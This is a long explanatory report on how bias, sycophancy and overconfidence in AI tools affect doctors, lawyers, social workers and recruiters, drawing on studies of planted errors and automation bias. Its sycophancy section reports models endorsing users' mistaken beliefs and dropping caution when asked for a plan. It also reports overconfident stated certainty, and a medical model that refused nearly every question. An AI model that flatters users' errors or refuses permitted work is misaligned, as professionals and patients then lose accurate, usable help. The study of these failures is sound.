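Running the tool again helps with random mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person can wash without help, the majority answer from three runs of the evenly unreliable tool would be wrong only 0.7% of the time if its mistakes were independent from one run to the next. Under the same assumption, the biased tool's majority answer would still be wrong 37% of the time for the smaller group. But if something in the notes misleads the model, it will probably do so every time, and all three runs will give the same wrong answer. A different model may share the problem.

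Bias also distorts totals, because errors in one direction don't cancel. Suppose a council uses a tool to estimate the weekly hours of home care that 400 people need, and each estimate is off by two hours. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the total will typically be off by about 40 hours. If every estimate is too low, the total will be 800 hours short.

Someone who has measured a consistent bias can correct for it, which isn't possible with random mistakes. The council could add two hours to every estimate, or have a person write all the summaries for the affected group. Finding the bias is harder, and usually takes a deliberate test.

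### Trust in official-looking text

Hospital letters are usually more reliable than posts on internet forums, so a model trained on both can come to associate a clinical style with truth. This association is often useful, but it can lead the model to accept a mistake in an official document.

Mahmud Omar and other researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested for this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary for health managers, describes the method. Two doctors inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The researchers also collected 140 false health claims from online forums and used invented clinical cases. They tested 20 language models on this material in more than 3.4 million runs. In the neutral prompt, they asked the models to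 identify anything medically false. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives the figures as nine models and more than a million prompts.

Overall, the models accepted the false claims about 32% of the time, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives rates of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for forum posts. One of the study's leaders told Reuters that the figure for hospital notes was almost 47%. One note contained false advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk, and several models accepted it.

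The researchers had asked the models to look for false statements, so 46.1% is how often the models failed when told to check. A doctor who asks for a summary of the notes doesn't tell the model to check them, so it might miss false advice more often.

Style alone may not explain the gap between notes and forum posts, because the claims also differed. Some forum claims were wild, including one about rectal garlic, while the claim about cold milk in the notes sounds harmless. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the invented cases, although doctors had written those too.

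The researchers tested the effect of authority more cleanly by keeping a claim the same and changing the words around it. When told that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim, the models accepted it more often overall, though not noticeably more often for forum posts. When told that many people supported the claim, they accepted it in roughly one case in eight, a drop of almost 20 percentage points.

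Larger models did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Dennstädt describes as the most robust, accepted 10.6%. Extra training on medical text did not always improve results, and some medical models did much worse than GPT-4o. The medical model MediPhi accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

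GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so their rates are probably lower. Only a new test would show whether they still rely too heavily on official documents. A hospital could run such a test on its own tool by adding known mistakes to old discharge notes and counting how many the tool reports.

### The patient's group

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It is the best-known case of a medical tool that disadvantaged one group, though it was not a language model. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible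 AI in healthcare* describes how using cost as a stand-in can build existing inequalities into a prediction in this way.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one cost the hospital $8,000 last year and the other cost $5,000 because she couldn't get time off work for appointments. If the pattern continues, a tool that ranks need by predicted cost could predict both patients' costs for next year to the dollar and still rank her need too low. Comparing its predictions with the actual costs would reveal no errors.

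A language model has no single formula for need that an auditor could inspect, but researchers can change one detail about a patient and see whether the answer changes. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Omar and other researchers did this. They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, with different social and demographic backgrounds but identical clinical details. Nine language models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

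The models changed their recommendations only occasionally, but the changes followed a pattern. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes, and more often recommended no further testing for patients with low incomes. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when cases were labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

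The bias can therefore lead to too much care as well as too little. The differences in this study appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported them. A patient's background can still matter medically, since someone who sleeps outdoors may need a different plan for leaving hospital.

A doctor who read one of these recommendations would have trouble spotting the problem. It may be reasonable to scan a wealthy patient with a headache, and also reasonable not to scan a poor patient with the same headache. To see that income made the difference, the doctor would need to compare the recommendation with one for the same patient at a different income, but the doctor sees only the recommendation for the patient's actual income.

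The disadvantaged group can change with the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and found that biases linked to education were less common than those linked to sex, ethnicity, income or insurance. Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication. When writing cases for teaching medical students, Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to underrepresent ethnic minorities. A hospital that changes supplier may therefore change which patients the errors affect.

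*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research and reported that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias in the models found it. The share of models that are biased may be lower, because researchers tend to test where they expect a problem and journals may be less interested in a study that finds nothing.

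*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) found one model biased and another apparently unbiased on the same task. Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's records and made a second version of each with only the sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

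Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, but Google's Gemma showed several. Gemma's summaries used terms for physical health about 5% more often for men and terms for mental health about 8% more often. The word "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. From otherwise identical notes, Gemma described a man of 84 as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and the woman as independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations. In another pair, it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid for the man but wrote "health complications" for the woman.

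Few of these differences came from hallucination. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary included a condition that was missing from the original. Gemma mostly left out or softened women's problems. Such a summary would usually pass a support check, because the notes support its contents. A social worker would need a completeness check to discover how much is missing, but that requires reading the full notes, which the tool was meant to avoid.

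Tests for bias can be biased too. Rickman considered three programs that score how positive or negative a text is. One of them gave significantly different scores to the original notes depending only on the person's sex, so Rickman dropped it. If Rickman had kept it, the results would have mixed the scoring program's bias with the models' own.

Both newer models were small ones from 2024, and the notes were under 500 words, much shorter than a full care record. Rickman also didn't test whether social workers would offer women less help after reading Gemma's summaries, but there is a clear risk of this because councils allocate care according to need. Llama 3's good result may apply only to this kind of task, since another study Rickman cites found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. A council would learn more by running the same test on its own records,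 and Rickman has published the code.

### The wrong country or the wrong year

A claim for breach of contract generally expires after six years in England and after five in Scotland. Suppose a solicitor in Edinburgh asks an AI tool how long a client has to sue and doesn't mention Scotland. More has been written about English law, so the tool may answer "six years" and cite the English statute. The citation would pass an existence check, because the statute is real, and a support check, because the statute says six years. But a client who relied on the answer could miss the five-year limit and lose the claim.

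The language of a question can also influence which country's rules the answer follows. A question in Spanish might produce an answer based on the law of Spain or Mexico, even if the client lives in Texas. Answers can similarly favor outdated rules, because documents stating them have had longer to accumulate in the training text. If a drug threshold stood at 30 for ten years and a committee raised it to 50 last year, most documents that mention it will still give 30.

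These errors affect whoever differs from the default. If a law firm has nine offices in England and one in Scotland, a trial in London could go perfectly while the Edinburgh office gets wrong answers for months. The tool is biased in the same way as the one in the council example, except that the two groups differ by place instead of language.

Few studies measure these defaults directly, and the nearest evidence concerns missing facts in general. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites research by Yang and colleagues on prompts that left out necessary information. The models assumed a value for the missing fact without saying so 41.1% of the time. Changing the model or the wording of the prompt was also about twice as likely to make results worse when the prompt was incomplete. An update could therefore change a tool's unstated assumptions after a firm has tested it.

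More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Lou and Shin also cite a 2025 study in which training models to reason made them on average 24% worse at abstaining. A reasoning model may work carefully through English contract law without checking whether English law applies. The Edinburgh solicitor can prevent that error by stating the country and date in the question, but has to realise that the tool needs them.

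Clients may not know to include such details, as a professional usually would. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks overstate how well models would serve people without a lawyer, because experts have already tidied the questions. Lay people leave out important facts, bury others in a long story and make spelling mistakes. When Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences to 100 law exam questions, the accuracy of three OpenAI models generally fell. The sample was small and the models were old and mostly lightweight, so this is weak evidence about current tools. But it suggests that an adviser who pastes in a client's own account may get worse answers than one who rewrites it first, and that the clients who write least clearly would be affected most.

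### Agreement with a mistaken user

A model may also favour whatever the user already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. *When helpfulness backfires* describes it as a conflict between two aims of training, honesty (giving accurate and logically sound information) and helpfulness (doing what the user asks). If a doctor asks for a letter explaining why a patient should stop a drug, and the reason is false, a model can't fully meet both aims.

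Sycophancy is particularly harmful to anyone who uses a tool for a second opinion. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 10% of cases, and so is the tool. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. Now suppose the tool agrees with the doctor in 80% of the cases where the doctor is wrong, and makes its other errors in cases the doctor gets right. Its overall error rate can still be 10%, but both will be wrong in 8% of cases. In those cases, the doctor will take the tool's agreement as confirmation.

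To test the effect of authority, the Mount Sinai researchers included a prompt in which the user claimed to be a senior clinician and endorsed a false recommendation. This made the models more likely to agree. Senior doctors who mention their rank may therefore get less useful correction from such tools than students do.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested a less obvious form of agreement on four models from 2026: OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI, each with figures that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. For example, if the teams that use an AI tool most also sell most, the tool may have raised sales, or the best teams may have adopted it first.

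Okumura gave the models each scenario in an academic setting and in a practical one, where a user wanted advice for a business decision. A reply counted as cautious if it acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient, gave specific reasons and proposed further checks. Between 91.7% and 100% of each model's replies were cautious in the academic setting, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% in the practical one. When the user asked for a concrete recommendation or an explanation to give to others, only one reply in 200 was cautious.

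In these scenarios, a request for a plan assumes that the evidence can support one, even if the user states nothing false. The models mostly replied as if that assumption were true. Okumura suggests that training on human feedback is partly responsible, citing earlier research in which people preferred replies that matched their expectations.

A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider its judgment in terms of causal relationships restored caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. So the models could produce the warning, and a consultant could get it by adding one sentence. But the correct response in all six scenarios was to withhold judgment, so a model that withheld judgment on every causal claim would have scored perfectly. The experiment doesn't show whether the follow-up would also make models too cautious about sound evidence. Okumura also set a strict standard for caution, which a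 brief practical answer with one sensible caveat could fail to meet.

Lou and Shin expect the same problem in law. They think the most worrying and probably the most likely outcome for people without a lawyer is that a model will accept their mistaken legal beliefs and build on them. They didn't test this prediction, but it fits the other evidence. A false belief is also harder to correct than a missing country, because the user has no reason to suspect it.

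### When people follow a biased recommendation

A biased tool does less harm if the people using it notice the bias and resist it. Many employers count on this. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well that review works. They asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist applicants for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each participant saw five CVs at a time and had four minutes to choose three. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth applicant lacked the right qualifications and was included to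 hide the purpose of the study and catch people who weren't paying attention.

Participants first chose without advice and then with three sets of recommendations, which they believed came from an AI system. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of three real language models. Two of the researchers had previously audited such models and reported significant discrimination by some systems, especially against Black men (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*).

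Because participants had to choose three people, a normal shortlist contained either one or two white applicants. The table shows how often shortlists for the better-paid jobs contained two.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | Shortlists with two white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white applicants | 74% | 75% |
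| Completely in favour of white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Completely against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

People showed little bias of their own, and their choices matched the moderately biased advice almost exactly. They resisted the one-sided advice slightly more. The results for the lower-paid jobs were similar, with 85% and 14% for the two one-sided versions.

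The 90% figure can give too strong an impression, because even a shortlist that followed the one-sided advice had to include one applicant from the other group. White applicants' share of interview places therefore rose from about 50% to 63%, where the maximum possible was 67%. An employer with only two places to fill could produce a much larger gap.

The applicants were also equally good on paper, so a participant with four minutes and no reason to prefer one CV over another could sensibly use the recommendation to break the tie. The experiment shows that a biased tool can determine who is chosen when applicants are closely matched, as they often are in hiring, but not that people would reject a clearly better applicant on the tool's recommendation.

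Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as low quality still followed them. They were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white applicants for well-paid jobs when the advice was completely against those applicants. Among participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them, one-sided advice changed choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 when it went against them. These participants may have recognised only the familiar kind of discrimination. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

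An earlier experiment gives that explanation some support. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Alexandra Sach studied AI recommendations that favoured German or Turkish applicants, and Wilson and colleagues report that people relied on the advice less when they noticed the bias. Training people to recognise it might therefore help. In the American study, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing, and their selection of applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job rose by about 13%. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, so an employer shouldn't expect much from such a test alone.

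The participants were online volunteers rather than professional recruiters, although the researchers found no sign that hiring experience made a difference. All the applicants were men, and the recommendations came from a simulation. The researchers discarded about a third of the 2,300 trials, some because participants had chosen the unqualified applicant and others because of an error in the first round of recommendations. Recruiters who know the job and have more than four minutes might do better.

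An employer may run into bias even earlier, when deciding whether to buy a hiring tool. *BiasLab* (2026) tested language models on contested workplace questions, such as remote work, the length of the working week and gaps in employment. The models leaned consistently to one side, often by rejecting one position more strongly than they endorsed the other. All of them favoured using AI in hiring.

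## How often professionals follow wrong advice, and what persuades them

People who followed the biased advice in the hiring experiment weren't giving up a right answer. Medical questions more often have one right answer, and researchers can record what a doctor thinks before and after seeing a tool's advice. In these experiments, doctors often do better on average with the tool, but some abandon correct answers for wrong ones, particularly when a wrong answer appears to have evidence behind it.

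### Two measures of reliance

Adoption of correct advice is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to a correct AI answer. Resistance to wrong advice is how often a person who starts out right keeps that answer when the AI gives a wrong one. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. An ideal user would score 100% on both.

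Many studies count how often people follow correct advice and ignore incorrect advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, points out that such counts can't show whether a doctor learned something from the tool or already agreed with it. The two measures avoid this problem by using only cases in which either the person or the tool, but not both, starts out right. They aren't yet standard, and most of the experiments below report something else. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found limited research on whether fields agree about how to measure reliance.

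Average accuracy reveals little about resistance. Let *W* be the share of decisions in which the person starts out wrong and the tool is right, and *R* the share in which the person starts out right and the tool is wrong. If *a* is adoption, *r* is resistance and people change their answers only in response to the tool, then

change in accuracy = *a* × *W* − (1 − *r*) × *R*

When a good tool advises people who often make mistakes, *W* is much larger than *R*, so the average depends mainly on adoption. In an invented example, doctors make 1,000 decisions. In 200 they start out wrong and the tool is right, and in 50 they start out right and the tool is wrong. With an adoption rate of 60%, they correct 120 errors. If their resistance is 80%, they give up 10 right answers, and accuracy rises by 11 percentage points. If it is 20%, they give up 40, and accuracy still rises by 8 points. A hospital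 that measured only accuracy would call the tool a success even if its doctors gave up their right answer in four out of five cases where the tool contradicted it.

### Doctors and a tool that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of reliance among skin specialists in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a retrieval tool called CORA, which for this study searched European clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. If CORA rated the results insufficient, it rewrote the query and searched again, up to a total of three searches. A language model then chose an answer and listed the passages it had used.

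Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted and source names hidden, and marked whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their original answer. The wrong answers were CORA's own mistakes, and the invitation to the study didn't mention that there would be any.

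Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Adoption of correct advice was 64.3% and resistance to wrong advice was 64.6%, so the doctors were neither obeying the tool blindly nor ignoring it. The published counts allow a fuller breakdown, partly by subtraction:

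| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

Wrong advice can explain at most 17 of the 23 abandoned answers, because CORA had agreed with the doctor in the other six. The doctors more often erred by rejecting good advice, keeping a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one. They would have scored 87.5% by copying CORA every time, and 94% by choosing the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it.

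The table also shows that the doctors' average accuracy depended little on whether they resisted CORA's wrong advice. If they had followed CORA in all 48 cases where they were right and it was wrong, their accuracy would still have risen from 70.8% to 78.4%.

Their reliance varied greatly with how they judged the citations:

| | No citation seemed to support CORA's answer | At least one seemed to support it |
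|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Without such a citation, they almost always kept their own answer.

Trusting an answer with a supportive citation was reasonable. Three doctors rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But relying on citations misleads doctors in the few cases where a wrong answer comes with a convincing passage. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a passage often concerns the right disease or drug but lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

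In those 23 cases, the doctors' support check made matters worse. The researchers expected the whole session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes a question, and told the doctors not to look anything up elsewhere. A doctor who can open the full guideline might do better, but one who doesn't have to rate the passages might not read them at all.

The figures of 92.0% and 34.8% come from 25 and 23 decisions, so the true size of the difference is uncertain (the 95% confidence intervals are 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%). The researchers also didn't control which citations looked supportive. Doctors who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely both to see a passage as supportive and to switch. If so, some of the difference came from that doubt rather than from the citations. To settle this, researchers would have to attach strong, weak and irrelevant passages to the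 same answers at random.

It is unclear how much CORA's answers and their citations each contributed to the overall gain in accuracy, because no group saw the answers without the citations, and some doctors may have corrected themselves simply by looking at the question again. The study also used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the full collection.

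CORA's answers came from Llama 4 Scout, an older model that a clinic can run on its own computers. With the same retrieval system, GPT-5 correctly answered 93.0% of a larger set of the questions. A stronger model would therefore have given the doctors fewer wrong answers, though the remaining ones might have been just as persuasive.

### Planted errors

Good tools make few mistakes, so researchers who want to study wrong advice often write it themselves. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists sorted breast X-rays into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

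The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was. In a screening programme, such errors lead to unnecessary further tests.

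These drops don't measure how well the radiologists resisted wrong advice, because they never rated the images without advice. Some would have chosen the wrong category anyway, and correct suggestions may have raised the roughly 80% scores. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, attributes the evidence that reliance on AI harms performance to single or limited studies. That evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

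*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in a language model's advice to doctors. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training covering what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had error-free recommendations, while the other half had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

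The doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Since the advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average. The effect on doctors who read the advice may have been even larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

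The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also can't show whether partly flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked unaided.

Warnings didn't protect management consultants either, in a 2023 experiment by the BCG Henderson Institute, part of Boston Consulting Group, with Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and other academics. More than 750 of the firm's consultants took part, some with GPT-4 and some without. Those who used it to develop ideas for new products performed 40% better than those who worked without it, but those who used it on a business problem beyond its abilities did 23% worse. Even participants warned about wrong answers did not challenge the output.

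GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model may well solve that business problem. But the consultants' difficulty is still relevant: they were skilled, and they had trouble recognising which task suited the tool. On the product task, they did best when they left GPT-4's output unedited, but doing the same on the business problem would have hurt them.

### Experience and time pressure

Experience seems to protect professionals from wrong advice, though not reliably. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented reports of breast scans. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, and half of the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate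 was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. When the patient had cancer and the estimate was too low, their score fell from 92% to 48%. More advanced trainees scored about 90% with either kind of estimate.

A study of a different kind of scan found a similar result. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examined how nine readers responded when an AI system marked harmless features in the brain's arteries as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges. The false alarms led inexperienced readers to judge far fewer scans normal, but did not change the number for very experienced readers.

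| Experiment | What the figures compare | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct categories with right and wrong suggestions | 80% and 20% | 82% and 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct next steps with right and wrong estimates | 77% and 45% | 91% and 89% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | Scans judged normal without AI and with a false alarm | 63% and 23% | 63% and 63% |

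These results are more encouraging than those of the older review of automated aids, which found complacency in novices and experts alike. But the groups were tiny. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the top group in the mammogram experiment had only five people, and that they still lost almost half of their accuracy.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. The invented breast reports described the findings in words, so a well-trained reader could notice that an estimate of low risk didn't fit them. The advanced trainees did recognise bad estimates, typically rating their confidence in a wrong one at 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, while junior trainees typically rated theirs at 3. In the mammogram experiment, the readers had to interpret the image themselves.

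Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied experience and time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. One kind of genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. The experts judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

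With the AI's help, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 560 assisted judgments, they moved from the right side of the 25% line to the wrong side 38 times after bad advice, and from the wrong side to the right side only 29 times after good advice. A laboratory that measured only the average error would have missed this increase in samples on the wrong side of the line.

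The 38 cases make up about 7% of all assisted judgments, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. An earlier review of other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% isn't comparable with the 35% of cases in which the skin specialists gave in to wrong advice, because it is a share of all assisted judgments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert started out wrong. Some of the pathologists might also have changed their minds without the AI, since an estimate near 25% can easily land on either side of that figure on a second viewing. The AI was a specialised image detector that made large errors on about half of the images, so the balance of 38 to 29 shouldn't be applied to better tools.

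Wrong switches were no more common with the countdown than without it, at 19 each. But the mistaken estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's figure when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

Experienced pathologists shifted their answers less towards the AI's. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI shifted theirs more, so a professional's confidence in an AI-assisted answer isn't a sign of independent judgment.

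### Length, explanations and confident wording

A professional who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They showed 301 American adults answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, using only the question and the model's text. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to the answer, which users don't normally see.

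The researchers compared the models' own probabilities with people's ratings by calculating how often each scored a right answer higher than a wrong one. The models' probabilities did so in 75% to 78% of such pairs. The ratings of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so in only 59% to 60%, where chance is 50%. On the exam questions, these people also mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The probabilities were therefore a useful guide to the models' reliability, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to readers.

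The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the barest gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People trusted the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than the bare statements. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked answers correctly 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements.

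Confident wording had a strong effect too. People gave the highest ratings to answers that began with "I am sure", lower ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the lowest to "I am not sure". But such wording is a poor basis for judging an answer, because models often sound sure whether or not there is good reason to be. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites evidence that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious, which is when users most need to be told about doubts.

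Steyvers and colleagues tested members of the public using older models, and most participants didn't know the subjects. Doctors and lawyers can check a fluent paragraph against their own knowledge. Even so, explanations seem to help professionals accept good advice more than reject bad advice. *Explain To Decide* describes an experiment in which explanations affected whether participants adopted correct advice but had no significant effect on whether they resisted wrong advice.

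*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors often failed to improve, or did worse, after seeing a misleading answer about a rare blood disease. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect, though the estimate is very imprecise. The result makes sense because a model that has reached a wrong diagnosis will usually give reasons for it.

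Citations can work in the same way. Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment in which citations, even randomly chosen ones, increased people's trust in an answer. That experiment measured how much non-experts said they trusted an answer, whereas the skin specialists read the passages and made decisions.

Both doctors and lay people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, according to researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Among doctors, the effect was particularly strong when the recommendation came with an explanation. The skin specialists had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, so professionals who start by asking the tool may resist its mistakes less often than those specialists did.

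### When the tool voices doubt

If confident wording misleads people, wording that reflects the model's uncertainty could reduce the harm. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this effect by selecting responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. For these responses, people's ratings were closer to the true accuracy, and people were better at rating right answers above wrong ones.

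Yet their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. A lawyer who sees the same warning can look up the statute, given enough time, so doubt may be more useful to professionals than to the people in this study.

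*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) showed people an AI's uncertainty in three different forms while they answered hard medical questions. They got 65.7% right without this information and between 61.7% and 64.8% right with it, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The researchers suspect that the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty were often too optimistic. They also note that the questions were hard even for people who checked the answers. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions wrong.

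A general warning that AI can make mistakes is even less informative, because it appears on right and wrong answers alike. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about risk reduced people's trust in language models for health information but didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on them. On a five-point scale, that confidence averaged 3.85 with a warning and 3.97 without one. People who distrust every answer equally will follow less of the correct advice as well as less of the wrong advice.

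Signals about individual answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier Pakistani trial, three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

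The researchers in this trial signalled doubt through ratings that averaged the assessments of three language models from different families, rather than through ChatGPT's own wording. This can work when the other models detect the mistake, as they might if someone inserted it on purpose. It would fail if all the models made the same mistake, as different models did with some invented package names. A green light might then make the doctor less careful. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped.

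### When help outweighs harm

A tool that sometimes invents facts can still reduce the total number of errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system that Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. Specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE.

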